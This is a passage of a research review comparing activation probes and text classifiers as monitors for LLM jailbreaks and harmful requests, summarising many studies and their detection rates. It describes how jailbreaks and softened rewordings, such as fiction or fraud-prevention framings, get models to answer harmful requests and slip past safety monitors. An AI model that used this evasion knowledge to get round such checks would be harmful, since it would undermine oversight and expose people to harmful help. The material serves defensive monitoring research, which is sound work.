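*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the harder task. It used 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 kinds of attack, on five open models. An automated judge decided whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. The researchers trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the model's layers. They used equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, so guessing would be right half the time.

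On the types of attack used to train them, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for models that also accept images, whose activations formed clearly separate groups for successful jailbreaks, refused prompts and harmless prompts.

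Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful kinds of attack and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. Mean accuracy on the unseen attack was typically under 70%, and individual results often fell below the guessing baseline. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without specific safety training.

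One possible reason for the drop is that a probe can score well on familiar attacks just by detecting which method was used. Suppose half the attempts use a method that works nine times in ten, and half use one that works one time in ten. A probe that detected only the method would predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time, without any information about why a particular attempt succeeds. Success rates in the study did vary widely by method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the typical method worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%. Kirch and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, but a table of past success rates by method would have been a more demanding comparison.

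The results on unseen attacks may also somewhat understate how good the probes are. A probe could rank attempts of a new kind correctly and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its threshold. Nine kinds of attack are also not many to learn from.

However, when Kirch and colleagues shifted activations toward values that the probes associated with failed attacks, the models complied with fewer harmful requests. With the best type of probe, this worked better than briefly training the model on the same data to refuse. So the probes were probably detecting real causes of success that differed between kinds of attack.

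### Different attacks, different causes

Later work supports this explanation. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of attacks to find out why individual jailbreaks had worked. They selected pairs in which a model refused a plain request but answered a jailbreak version of it. Their method, LOCA, works as follows:

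1. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the first token of its reply in the two cases.
2. It estimates which single change to the jailbreak's activations would bring those probabilities closest to the refusal. Each change adjusts one sparse autoencoder feature at one token.
3. It sets that feature to its value from the refused request, then repeats the search, up to 20 times.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 225 pairs qualified. For the larger Gemma-3-27B, 438 qualified and the researchers tested 140, although the caption to their main results gives 50 requests. On Llama, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers made the first token match the refusal. Gemma needed about nine, and only in layers from the 36th onward. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

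In one example, LOCA restored the refusal with two changes, strengthening a feature that is active on harmful requests and weakening one that is active on harmless requests for computer code. Other explanations were harder to interpret. A matching first token also doesn't guarantee that the whole answer would be a refusal. LOCA needs a jailbreak that has already succeeded, so it can help explain why a jailbreak worked but can't predict whether one will.

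*HARC* (2026) compared three kinds of attack using one internal signal for harm and another for refusal. At the end of the prompt, the first attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, the second weakened the harm signal while the refusal signal became active, and the third weakened both. This could explain why some probes did worse than guessing. A probe that had learned to associate success with a weak refusal signal would predict that the second attack would fail even when it worked.

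Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on text outside the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. They tested seven models with three kinds of attack and five system prompts, each describing a personality. With one attack, Llama-2-7B answered 2% of harmful requests under its default settings and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. With another attack, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

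Park and colleagues found that an activation's position along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted which jailbreak attempts succeeded. This is encouraging for internal measures because the activation reflects both the system prompt and the attack. A fair comparison would give a text monitor the system prompt too.

### Do harm probes carry over any better?

Detecting harmful prompts is a possible fallback if jailbreak success is hard to predict for new attacks, but simple harm probes have also transferred badly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sets but fell sharply on others. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B went from 99.4% to below 1% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, so it classified nearly all of them as harmless.

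Wang and colleagues traced the problem to wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original sets, nearly matching the probes. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the prompt's structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded these prompts, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

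Adding an instruction to the prompt can help probes generalize to unseen datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on three models, holding out one of 13 datasets at a time. They added a short instruction after the user's text, asking the model to classify the message, and probed the activation at the end of that instruction. This improved AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points on average, and AUROC rose in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Naming the classes A and B worked about as well as naming them malicious and benign, so the probes may benefit more from the instruction's format than from any explanation of what harm is.

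*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports stronger transfer for a defense that adjusts selected parts of the model's attention mechanism. After training on harmful requests that contained no jailbreaks, the defended model rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks and accepted 98.5% of harmless prompts. It also wrongly refused 10.3% of prompts in a separate test of excessive caution. This is good evidence that a defense can work on attacks it has not seen, but the figures measure the altered model's behavior and don't show that anyone could have predicted which attacks would succeed on the original. Kramár and colleagues found that no single monitor design was best on every kind of new data, and that deliberate attacks remained difficult for all of them.

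Another approach is to detect that an attack is new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, monitor a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known kind of attack could have produced it. For each known kind *k*, they keep *n* example prompts and measure how far each one's activation lies from the center of the group. A new prompt *x* then receives a p-value:

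p_k(x) = (1 + number of examples at least as far from the center as x) / (n + 1)

With 99 examples, a prompt farther out than all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. For each known kind of attack, the detector averages −log p over the last ten prompts. If the smallest of these averages stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, no known attack fits well and the detector raises an alarm.

The detector caught 45.8% of unseen attacks, and a version that used the whole history of the stream caught 64.8%. Adding either version to existing defenses caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Because the detector needs a series of prompts, it is better suited to catching attackers who try repeatedly than those who succeed on their first attempt.

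### What a probe at the last token misses

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines how jailbreaks evade harm probes. Doda trained SafeSwitch-style probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on unseen harmful requests, in plain form and inside jailbreaks. The probes first compress each activation to 64 numbers. This might discard useful information, so Doda also tried wider probes, with up to 1,024 numbers.

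| Model | Plain harmful requests missed | Jailbreaks missed (64 numbers) | Jailbreaks missed (1,024 numbers) | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged (64 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 44.3% | 36.0% |

The wider probe helped somewhat on Llama, made almost no difference on Mistral and did worse on OLMo3. Lowering the threshold would have caught more jailbreaks but flagged still more harmless prompts.

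To see why width didn't solve the problem, Doda took the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and ordinary harmless prompts, which is a direction *d* in the space of activations. The share of this direction that the probe can register is:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Π keeps only the part of *d* that affects the probe's 64 numbers. The share was between 2.4% and 3.5% in the three models. For the difference between the plain harmful and harmless prompts used in training, it was 9.0% to 12.6%. For a random direction, it would be about 1.6%, which is 64 divided by the 4,096 numbers in each activation. So the probes captured very little of the difference between the missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

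The jailbreaks that the probes caught still had activations toward the harmful side of the contrast learned in training, but the text surrounding the request had apparently moved the activations of the missed ones away from it. Training a wider probe on the same plain prompts would not push it to learn the direction of that shift.

The evidence of harm was often present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probe flagged all 279 when applied to the tokens of that request. Using the highest score at any token doesn't work, because it flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless prompt in XSTest.

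A method that tracked how activations changed across the user's text did much better. It compared each prompt with typical sequences from harmful and harmless prompts, and caught 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks while flagging 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. But the prompts were labeled only as harmful or harmless, so these results don't show which jailbreaks the model would answer.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports that activations separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in eight models. Kadali and Papalexakis also used scores based on these activations to block jailbreaks in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed, by skipping layers where a prompt strongly resembled a jailbreak. In a test on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, the method blocked 78 of the jailbreaks, and 94 of the harmless prompts still got normal answers.

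With 100 jailbreaks, the 95% interval around that 78% runs from about 69% to 85%. The researchers also counted an attack as blocked whenever the output wasn't harmful, even if the output was incoherent or the attack would have failed anyway. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, and neither set included attacks produced by automated optimization, so the result doesn't show how well the method transfers to very different attacks.

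### Chance and disagreement about success

Even an ideal probe could not always predict the outcome, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) ran one jailbreak prompt 100 times on each of several models, and three of them complied in some runs and refused in others. For each model, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, so a yes-or-no forecast from it can do no better than always predicting the more likely outcome. If the prompt works 30% of the time, that forecast is right 70% of the time. A probe could still estimate the 30% chance, which may be more useful than a yes or no. In some of the models tested, the outcome could be predicted from activations once the response was under way.

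The judges that supply the labels also disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that they define success differently, so one may count a response as a successful jailbreak when another does not. Kirch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between their judge and another, but they were comparing success rates for whole groups of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that two judges can report the same rate and still disagree about individual responses. This matters because a probe learns from the labels on individual responses.

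### Knowing the answer and giving it

Probes can often predict what a jailbroken model will say. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used jailbreaks to get three open models to state figures they normally refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in a country. They collected a number for each subject, which was a country, occupation, politician or invented name. Separately, they gave the model a harmless sentence stating only that a document described the subject, and recorded the activation at the sentence's last token. They trained a linear probe to predict the number from this activation.

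For the average IQ of countries, the correlation between the predicted answers and the model's actual answers was above 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, it was around 0.7 on most questions in the largest model, and often lower in the two smaller ones. These correlations come from whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat too high. The model's answers may also be false, and many of the questions have no reliable answer.

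Probes trained on an earlier version of each model, from before it was trained to refuse, sometimes worked on the later version. Safety training apparently left much of the information the probes detect intact and mainly stopped the model from stating it. That information may still influence other answers. For some questions about occupations, the probe's predictions correlated above 0.7 with the model's choices when a jailbreak made it compare two occupations.

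None of this helps predict whether a jailbreak will work, because the probe only estimates which number the model would give if it answered. The harmless sentence contains neither the forbidden question nor the jailbreak, so its activation is the same whether the later attempt succeeds or fails. Shrivastava and Holtzman also left out every case in which the jailbreak failed, because there was no number to predict. Under Ajzen and Fishbein's correspondence principle, the measure matches the topic of the behavior but not the action, which here is answering the forbidden question.

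## Do internal monitors catch harmful requests that the model itself answers?

A monitor that flags harmful requests is useful mainly for those the model would answer, since flagging a request the model would refuse anyway changes little. Internal monitors looked promising for this because some research suggested that a model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it.

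### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The research began with studies of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. This difference is a direction in activation space, called the refusal direction. Removing it from the activations made chat models comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect.

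Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that a model's signal for harm is distinct from its refusal direction. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens between the request and the reply. At each position, they located two groups of activations, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group was closer to the activations from harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

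At the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests the model answered were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless group. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)

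The researchers also steered models along each direction while asking them whether a prompt could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" or "No." For harmless prompts, adding the harm direction changed "No" to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No." The two directions clearly have different effects, but this is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the refusal direction also changed "Certainly" to "No" for a request about making a bomb. When a reader raised a similar point under their post on the forum LessWrong, they replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words of refusal.

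Zhao and colleagues chose the two positions because models refused far less often without the fixed tokens that follow the request, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models and found that removing the tokens mostly made the replies incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests the model seemed to accept rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those it actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

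### How Latent Guard works

Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It needs about 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. For each layer ℓ, the average activation of the harmful requests is μ⁺ and that of the harmless ones is μ⁻. A new request *x*, with activation h_ℓ(x) at that layer, receives the score:

score(x) = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [cos(h_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ⁻)]

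The sum includes the model's *L* layers and the list of numbers that enters the first layer. If a request's cosine similarity at one layer is 0.62 with the harmful average and 0.58 with the harmless one, that layer contributes 0.04. Latent Guard flags the request if the average over all layers is zero or higher. The original version reads activations at the end of the request, where the harm signal should remain even if a jailbreak suppresses refusal.

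In the first results, the internal monitor Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasively worded prompts that had jailbroken the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a text monitor from Meta. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal.

However, the two monitors may have had very different false-alarm rates. Mishra and colleagues later found that persuasive wording hardly affected how well Llama Guard 3 ranked requests, but pushed most scores below its threshold for flagging them. It flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. When they matched the false-alarm rates, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful requests than Latent Guard on all 15 models they tested.

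### The same requests in softer wording

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors specifically on harmful requests that the model answered. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. In one example, the blunt version is a request for a plan to rob an old woman, and the indirect version is a novelist's question about a character who takes advantage of an elderly neighbor. Two people checked 100 sets of three versions. One judged that the versions were requests for the same thing in 97 sets, and the other judged that they were in all 100.

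Karne gave each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. In all, it refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. Two automated graders compared the responses with the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

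Karne then set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The three internal monitors were a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token), and a version of Latent Guard. The table shows results for these and four text monitors on the indirect wording. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past each monitor in a wording that the model answered.

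| Monitor | Type | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | internal | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | internal | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | internal | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |

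The internal monitors caught fewer of the harmful requests that the model answered than three of the four text monitors did, although they caught more of the refused requests than any text monitor. This weakness doesn't show in their overall AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts, which was between 0.83 and 0.92 when the wording was the same.

Allowing more false alarms helped all the monitors but did not remove the gap. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the linear probe still missed 107 of the 344 requests and Latent Guard missed 170, while WildGuard missed 39. Combining monitors helped little. All seven together, with a joint false-alarm rate of 1%, missed 184 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard did alone. Karne's monitors had only the prompt, and 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. Cunningham and colleagues had found that a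 probe and a text monitor made usefully different errors, but their monitors also had access to the model's response.

The answered requests at any one level differ from the refused ones, so they could be less serious. Karne checked this for the text monitors by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. Taken together, these monitors caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones in every category. They also showed a similar overall pattern with a second model, Qwen3-32B, although the gap disappeared for gpt-oss-safeguard at the indirect wording. Karne tested the internal monitors only on Gemma.

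### Why wording affects both the model and its monitors

Karne measured the harm signal at the end of each request, in units of its standard deviation among harmless prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. The signal averaged 3.1 for indirect requests that the model refused and 1.2 for those it answered. Across the 344 requests, the signal was on average 3.8 lower in the softer version, which the model answered, than in the blunt version. Latent Guard relies on the harm signal staying high when the model complies, but here the signal fell along with the model's tendency to refuse.

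Weak signals make harm harder to detect, but they could help predict the model's behavior. If a developer already knows that a request is harmful, a weak signal suggests that the model will answer it. The refusal signal just before the reply was especially informative. It exceeded its 1% threshold for 94% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 27% of those it answered. Predicting refusal above that threshold and compliance below it would have been right for about 83% of these requests, compared with 53% for always predicting compliance. But harmless requests also produce weak signals, so a developer would need some other way to recognize the harm.

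The signals for harm and refusal may weaken together because one influences the other. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusals leveled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal lay outside the moral content, so a weaker harm signal can only partly explain a weaker refusal signal. A less thorough test on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals depended on broader moral content.

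Karne also tested whether bluntness itself affects a monitor's verdict. The experiment used Qwen3Guard, a text monitor that is itself a language model and so has activations of its own:

1. Karne took half of the requests and calculated how Qwen3Guard's activations changed, on average, from the indirect version to the blunt one.
2. Karne added this change to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, choosing only requests that Gemma had answered. The text stayed the same.
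3. Karne repeated the test with random changes of the same size, and with a change calculated entirely from harmless requests in indirect and blunt wording.

Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the requests before the intervention, 91% after half of the average change and 100% after all of it. Random changes had almost no effect. The change calculated from harmless requests raised the rate to 96%, so Qwen3Guard evidently flags blunt wording as harmful even when the bluntness comes from harmless text. The experiment altered this text monitor and not Gemma or its probes, so the only evidence that the same explanation applies to the internal monitors is the matching fall in their scores.

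Retraining can make a monitor much less sensitive to wording. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and 450 harmless ones, each in three wordings. On new requests, it caught 89% of the indirect harmful ones that the model answered, up from 24%. The main drawback was that it flagged 9.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the collection with alarming words, up from 0.4%. When trained on the harmful versions without matching harmless ones, the monitor caught 98% but flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Karne did not retrain the internal monitors, and a probe trained on the same data might improve as much.

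### Judging the request or predicting refusal

Mishra and colleagues tested whether an internal score reflects a judgment of the request or the model's plan to refuse it, the quantities *J* and *P* in their formula for a monitor's score. Because the two usually rise together, it isn't enough to check whether a score predicts refusals. A word-counting classifier with no access to any activations ranked refused harmful requests above answered ones with a median AUROC of 0.62. The researchers therefore compared pairs of models, using only requests that one model refused and the other answered. For models A and B, π_AB is the AUROC with which A's score ranks A's refusals above the requests A answered. π_BA is the same quantity for B's score and B's refusals. Their disagreement statistic is:

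Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose the two scores are identical because both depend only on the text. If A's score ranks A's refusals correctly 70% of the time, B's identical score must rank B's refusals correctly 30% of the time, since B refused exactly the requests that A answered. Π is then 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each score instead reflects its own model's plan, both values could be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4.

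For comparison, the researchers used a score that should reflect only the plan, the probability that the model's reply would begin with a typical refusal opening such as "Sorry." On 1,048 prompts, this score had a Π of 0.45, while Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On a second set of 2,248 reworded prompts, Latent Guard's values were 0.05 and 0.42. These results support Zhao and colleagues' account of the two positions and extend it to 15 models. However, a value near zero doesn't completely rule out a plan, because any part of the plan that all the models share would cancel out.

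Measured just before the reply, Latent Guard's score predicted the model's behavior well, ranking refused harmful requests above answered ones with a median AUROC of 0.90. But the probability that the reply would open with a refusal did about as well, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.95 across the models, and it requires only the model's next-word probabilities, not a probe.

### Comparing monitors with the model's refusals

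The researchers then measured how many harmful requests each monitor caught among the 2,248 reworded prompts. The rewordings of harmful requests included spelling changes, slang, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests disguised as jailbreaks or made to sound alarming. The study covered 38 activation readers, each combining a scoring method, a training set and a position. Each monitor had the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals.

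To compare the probes fairly with text classifiers, the researchers trained two text classifiers on the same examples. One counted words and short phrases, and the other used sentence embeddings, in which a small separate language model represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. They also tested Llama Guard 3 and Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe that reads the prompt together with a written definition of harm. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught across the 15 models.

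| Monitor | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Word-counting classifier | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Jev | 66.8% |

Latent Guard did worse than the model's own refusals when it read activations at the end of the request, where scores mostly reflect a judgment. The linear probe, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, did about as well as both the refusals and the sentence-embedding classifier. Activations at this position therefore added little to what a small text classifier could learn from the same examples.

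Jev caught 52% of the harmful requests that the models had answered, far more than any activation reader. Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, caught 18%. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size or training data, and each use requires a call to an outside service, so Jev is not a low-cost alternative to a probe. But its results show that the text of these prompts contained much more evidence of harm than the activation readers detected.

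Latent Guard just before the reply was the only version to improve on refusals. Mishra and colleagues break its gain into two parts. If *r* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and h_ref and h_ans are the shares of refused and answered requests that the monitor catches, then:

gain = −r(1 − h_ref) + (1 − r)h_ans

The first term is the loss from refused requests that the monitor misses, and the second is the gain from answered requests that it catches. The median values were 0.32 for *r*, 0.94 for h_ref and 0.18 for h_ans. These medians give −0.32 × 0.06 + 0.68 × 0.18, or about +0.10. The reported median gain was lower, at +0.074.

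The difference arises because no single model had all three median values. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, the monitor caught 25% of the answered requests, well above the median. But that model refused 44% of harmful requests, and the monitor missed 17% of the requests it refused, so the gain was only about +0.06. The model with the median gain was Qwen2.5-7B, where the monitor caught 11% of the answered requests. For the same reason, subtracting the table's median for refusals from the median for Latent Guard overstates the gain.

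Even +0.074 probably overstates how much harm the monitor would prevent. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and counted every other reply as an answer. They had an outside language model check 135 supposed answers to harmful requests, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals that contained none of the listed phrases. When asked for statistics showing that blonde people are less intelligent, for instance, Qwen3-8B replied that there was no credible evidence for the claim.

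The check sampled from all supposed answers, not just those Latent Guard had flagged. The researchers read the openings of 12 flagged replies and found that three or four complied outright. Some of the gain may therefore be real, but the study doesn't show how much. Karne's labels are more reliable here because a language model judged each response and human annotators checked a sample.

Other results also suggest that Latent Guard's gain came from measuring the plan to refuse. Readers built to be refusal directions caught about as many harmful requests as Latent Guard, between 40% and 45%. Linear probes at the same position got worse when trained on more examples of harm. As the number of examples per class rose from 100 to 2,000, their median gain over refusals fell from +0.082 to −0.025 and their Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. Of the 38 readers, all those with a Π of at least 0.25 had a median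 gain of 0.04 to 0.10, and none with a lower Π gained more than about 0.03.

A continuous refusal score can still be useful because it can identify requests that the model came close to refusing, while the reply shows only whether it refused. But the score will miss requests that the model had little tendency to refuse. In one example, a request about creating fake invoices was framed as fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B explained the techniques, and both versions of Latent Guard, the linear probe and Llama Guard 3 all failed to flag the request.

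### Where activations did better

Activations had the clearest advantage on persuasively worded requests. The models refused only 4.7% of these requests, while most activation readers caught more, up to 26% at the end of the request. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class also ranked persuasive requests better than the sentence-embedding classifier did. Its AUROC was about 0.11 higher, and the advantage was reliable in all 15 models. When requests had only surface changes, such as slang or misspellings, the models refused 64.8%, and most activation readers caught fewer at the end of the request.

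Probes also did well on harmless requests with alarming words, such as one for synonyms that the user could "murder" in an essay. When the researchers matched false alarms on these prompts alone, probes with at least 500 training examples of each class beat refusals by a wide margin. With 2,000 examples, they caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusals did, while the best text classifier trained on the same examples caught only 3 points more. Both the probes and the classifier were trained on many similar harmless requests, so activations seem to have made it easier to learn to tell these requests from harmful ones.

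The improvement did not carry over to other harmless prompts. At the same threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of the harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of them. One false alarm was a question about Stephen Hawking's scientific work, placed inside a fake system message.

### How the choice of harmless prompts changes the result

Much of the disagreement between hopeful and discouraging results comes from the choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Mishra and colleagues also set it on ordinary harmless requests, of which the models refused about 1%. The linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, so it was largely responding to unusual wording, and the high detection rates support Zhao and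 colleagues less strongly than they appear to.

The same issue affects some of the strongest evidence for internal monitors, which comes from diffusion language models. These models start with a blank reply and fill in many positions at once, so they have activations for the reply before they write any of it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained one linear probe on activations from the prompt and another on those from the blank reply. They counted an attack as successful only if it passed the monitor and the model then gave harmful help, which is the right measure for answered requests.

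On the model LLaDA-8B, an average of 63.3% of attacks succeeded without a monitor, 11.3% with the prompt probe and 3.3% with both probes, which together stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The second probe helped most against an attack that mixes blanks into the prompt, reducing its success rate from 63.4% with the prompt probe alone to 8.6%. The probes worked less well on another model, Dream-7B, where one attack that hides the request inside an innocent task still succeeded 87% of the time.

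False alarms were rare on science questions, mathematics and programming tasks, averaging below 1% on LLaDA-8B. On XSTest, the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. These figures are encouraging, but none of these datasets contains harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, which caused many false alarms for Mishra and colleagues' probes. Another limitation is that most language models write one token at a time and have no activations for a blank reply.

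Most of the harmful prompts in these studies were rewritten from requests in public test collections, so real attempts at misuse may look quite different. The researchers read activations only from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most about 32 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues tested only fairly simple readers at two positions, so a monitor that combines information from many tokens might find evidence of harm that theirs missed. Karne's attention probe did combine information from many tokens, but it caught only 22% of the indirectly worded requests that the model answered.

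## Can activations give warning while the model is still reasoning or writing?

Once a model starts writing, some of the randomness that limits forecasts from the prompt is gone. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, the best yes-or-no forecast from the prompt is right 70% of the time. After a few sentences of reasoning, half of the runs might have a 5% chance of ending in a harmful answer and the other half a 55% chance. The overall rate would still be 30%, but the best forecast would now be right 75% of the time.

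A text monitor benefits from this too, since it can read the same sentences. A probe could still be better if it warned earlier, cost less to run, or was more accurate at the same moment.

### Information about text still to come

Activations might give earlier warning than outputs because they can carry information about words the model has not yet written. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models always choose the most likely next token, so that each prompt had a single response. They then trained small neural networks on the prompt's activations to predict features of that response that its first word would not reveal, such as its length, the animal introduced in a story, and the option chosen after explaining a multiple-choice question.

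The probes did better than chance on all six tasks, and they kept some of their accuracy on new datasets for the same task. They also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked. Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but they do not establish whether the information influences what the model writes. A text monitor might also predict some of these features from the prompt, since a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a request for a date.

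On two tasks, the researchers also applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and recovered toward the end. The fall may be partly because the probes were trained on activations at the end of the prompt and might not work as well on activations in the middle of a response. Still, the result suggests that a forecast from a single activation doesn't always improve as the model writes more.

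### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Chan and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison of probes and text monitors on a model's reasoning. They studied open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers of these models had started from models trained to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on mathematics and science, which made them more likely to comply. The experiment worked as follows:

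1. The researchers gave a model a harmful request and let it reason up to a fixed length, such as 500 tokens.
2. They split the reasoning into sentences and made a series of shortened versions, containing the first sentence, the first two, and so on.
3. For each version, they had the model write a final answer as if its reasoning had ended there.
4. An automated judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe.
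5. A linear probe read the activation at the end of the last remaining sentence and predicted the label.

The model s1.1-7B produced 10,263 pairs of reasoning and answer from the 313 requests in StrongReject, one of three public collections used. The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, and ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for the task. The researchers also applied the collections' own harm classifiers to the reasoning, and predicted an unsafe answer whenever the classifiers judged the reasoning harmful.

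The table compares the probe with the best text method in each test. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, which summarizes how well a monitor's scores rank cases across all thresholds. GPT-4.1-nano gave only verdicts, not scores, so it has no such figure. Random guessing would score about the percentage of answers that were safe.

| Model and requests | Chance | F1, best text method | F1, probe | Area, best text method | Area, probe |
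|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
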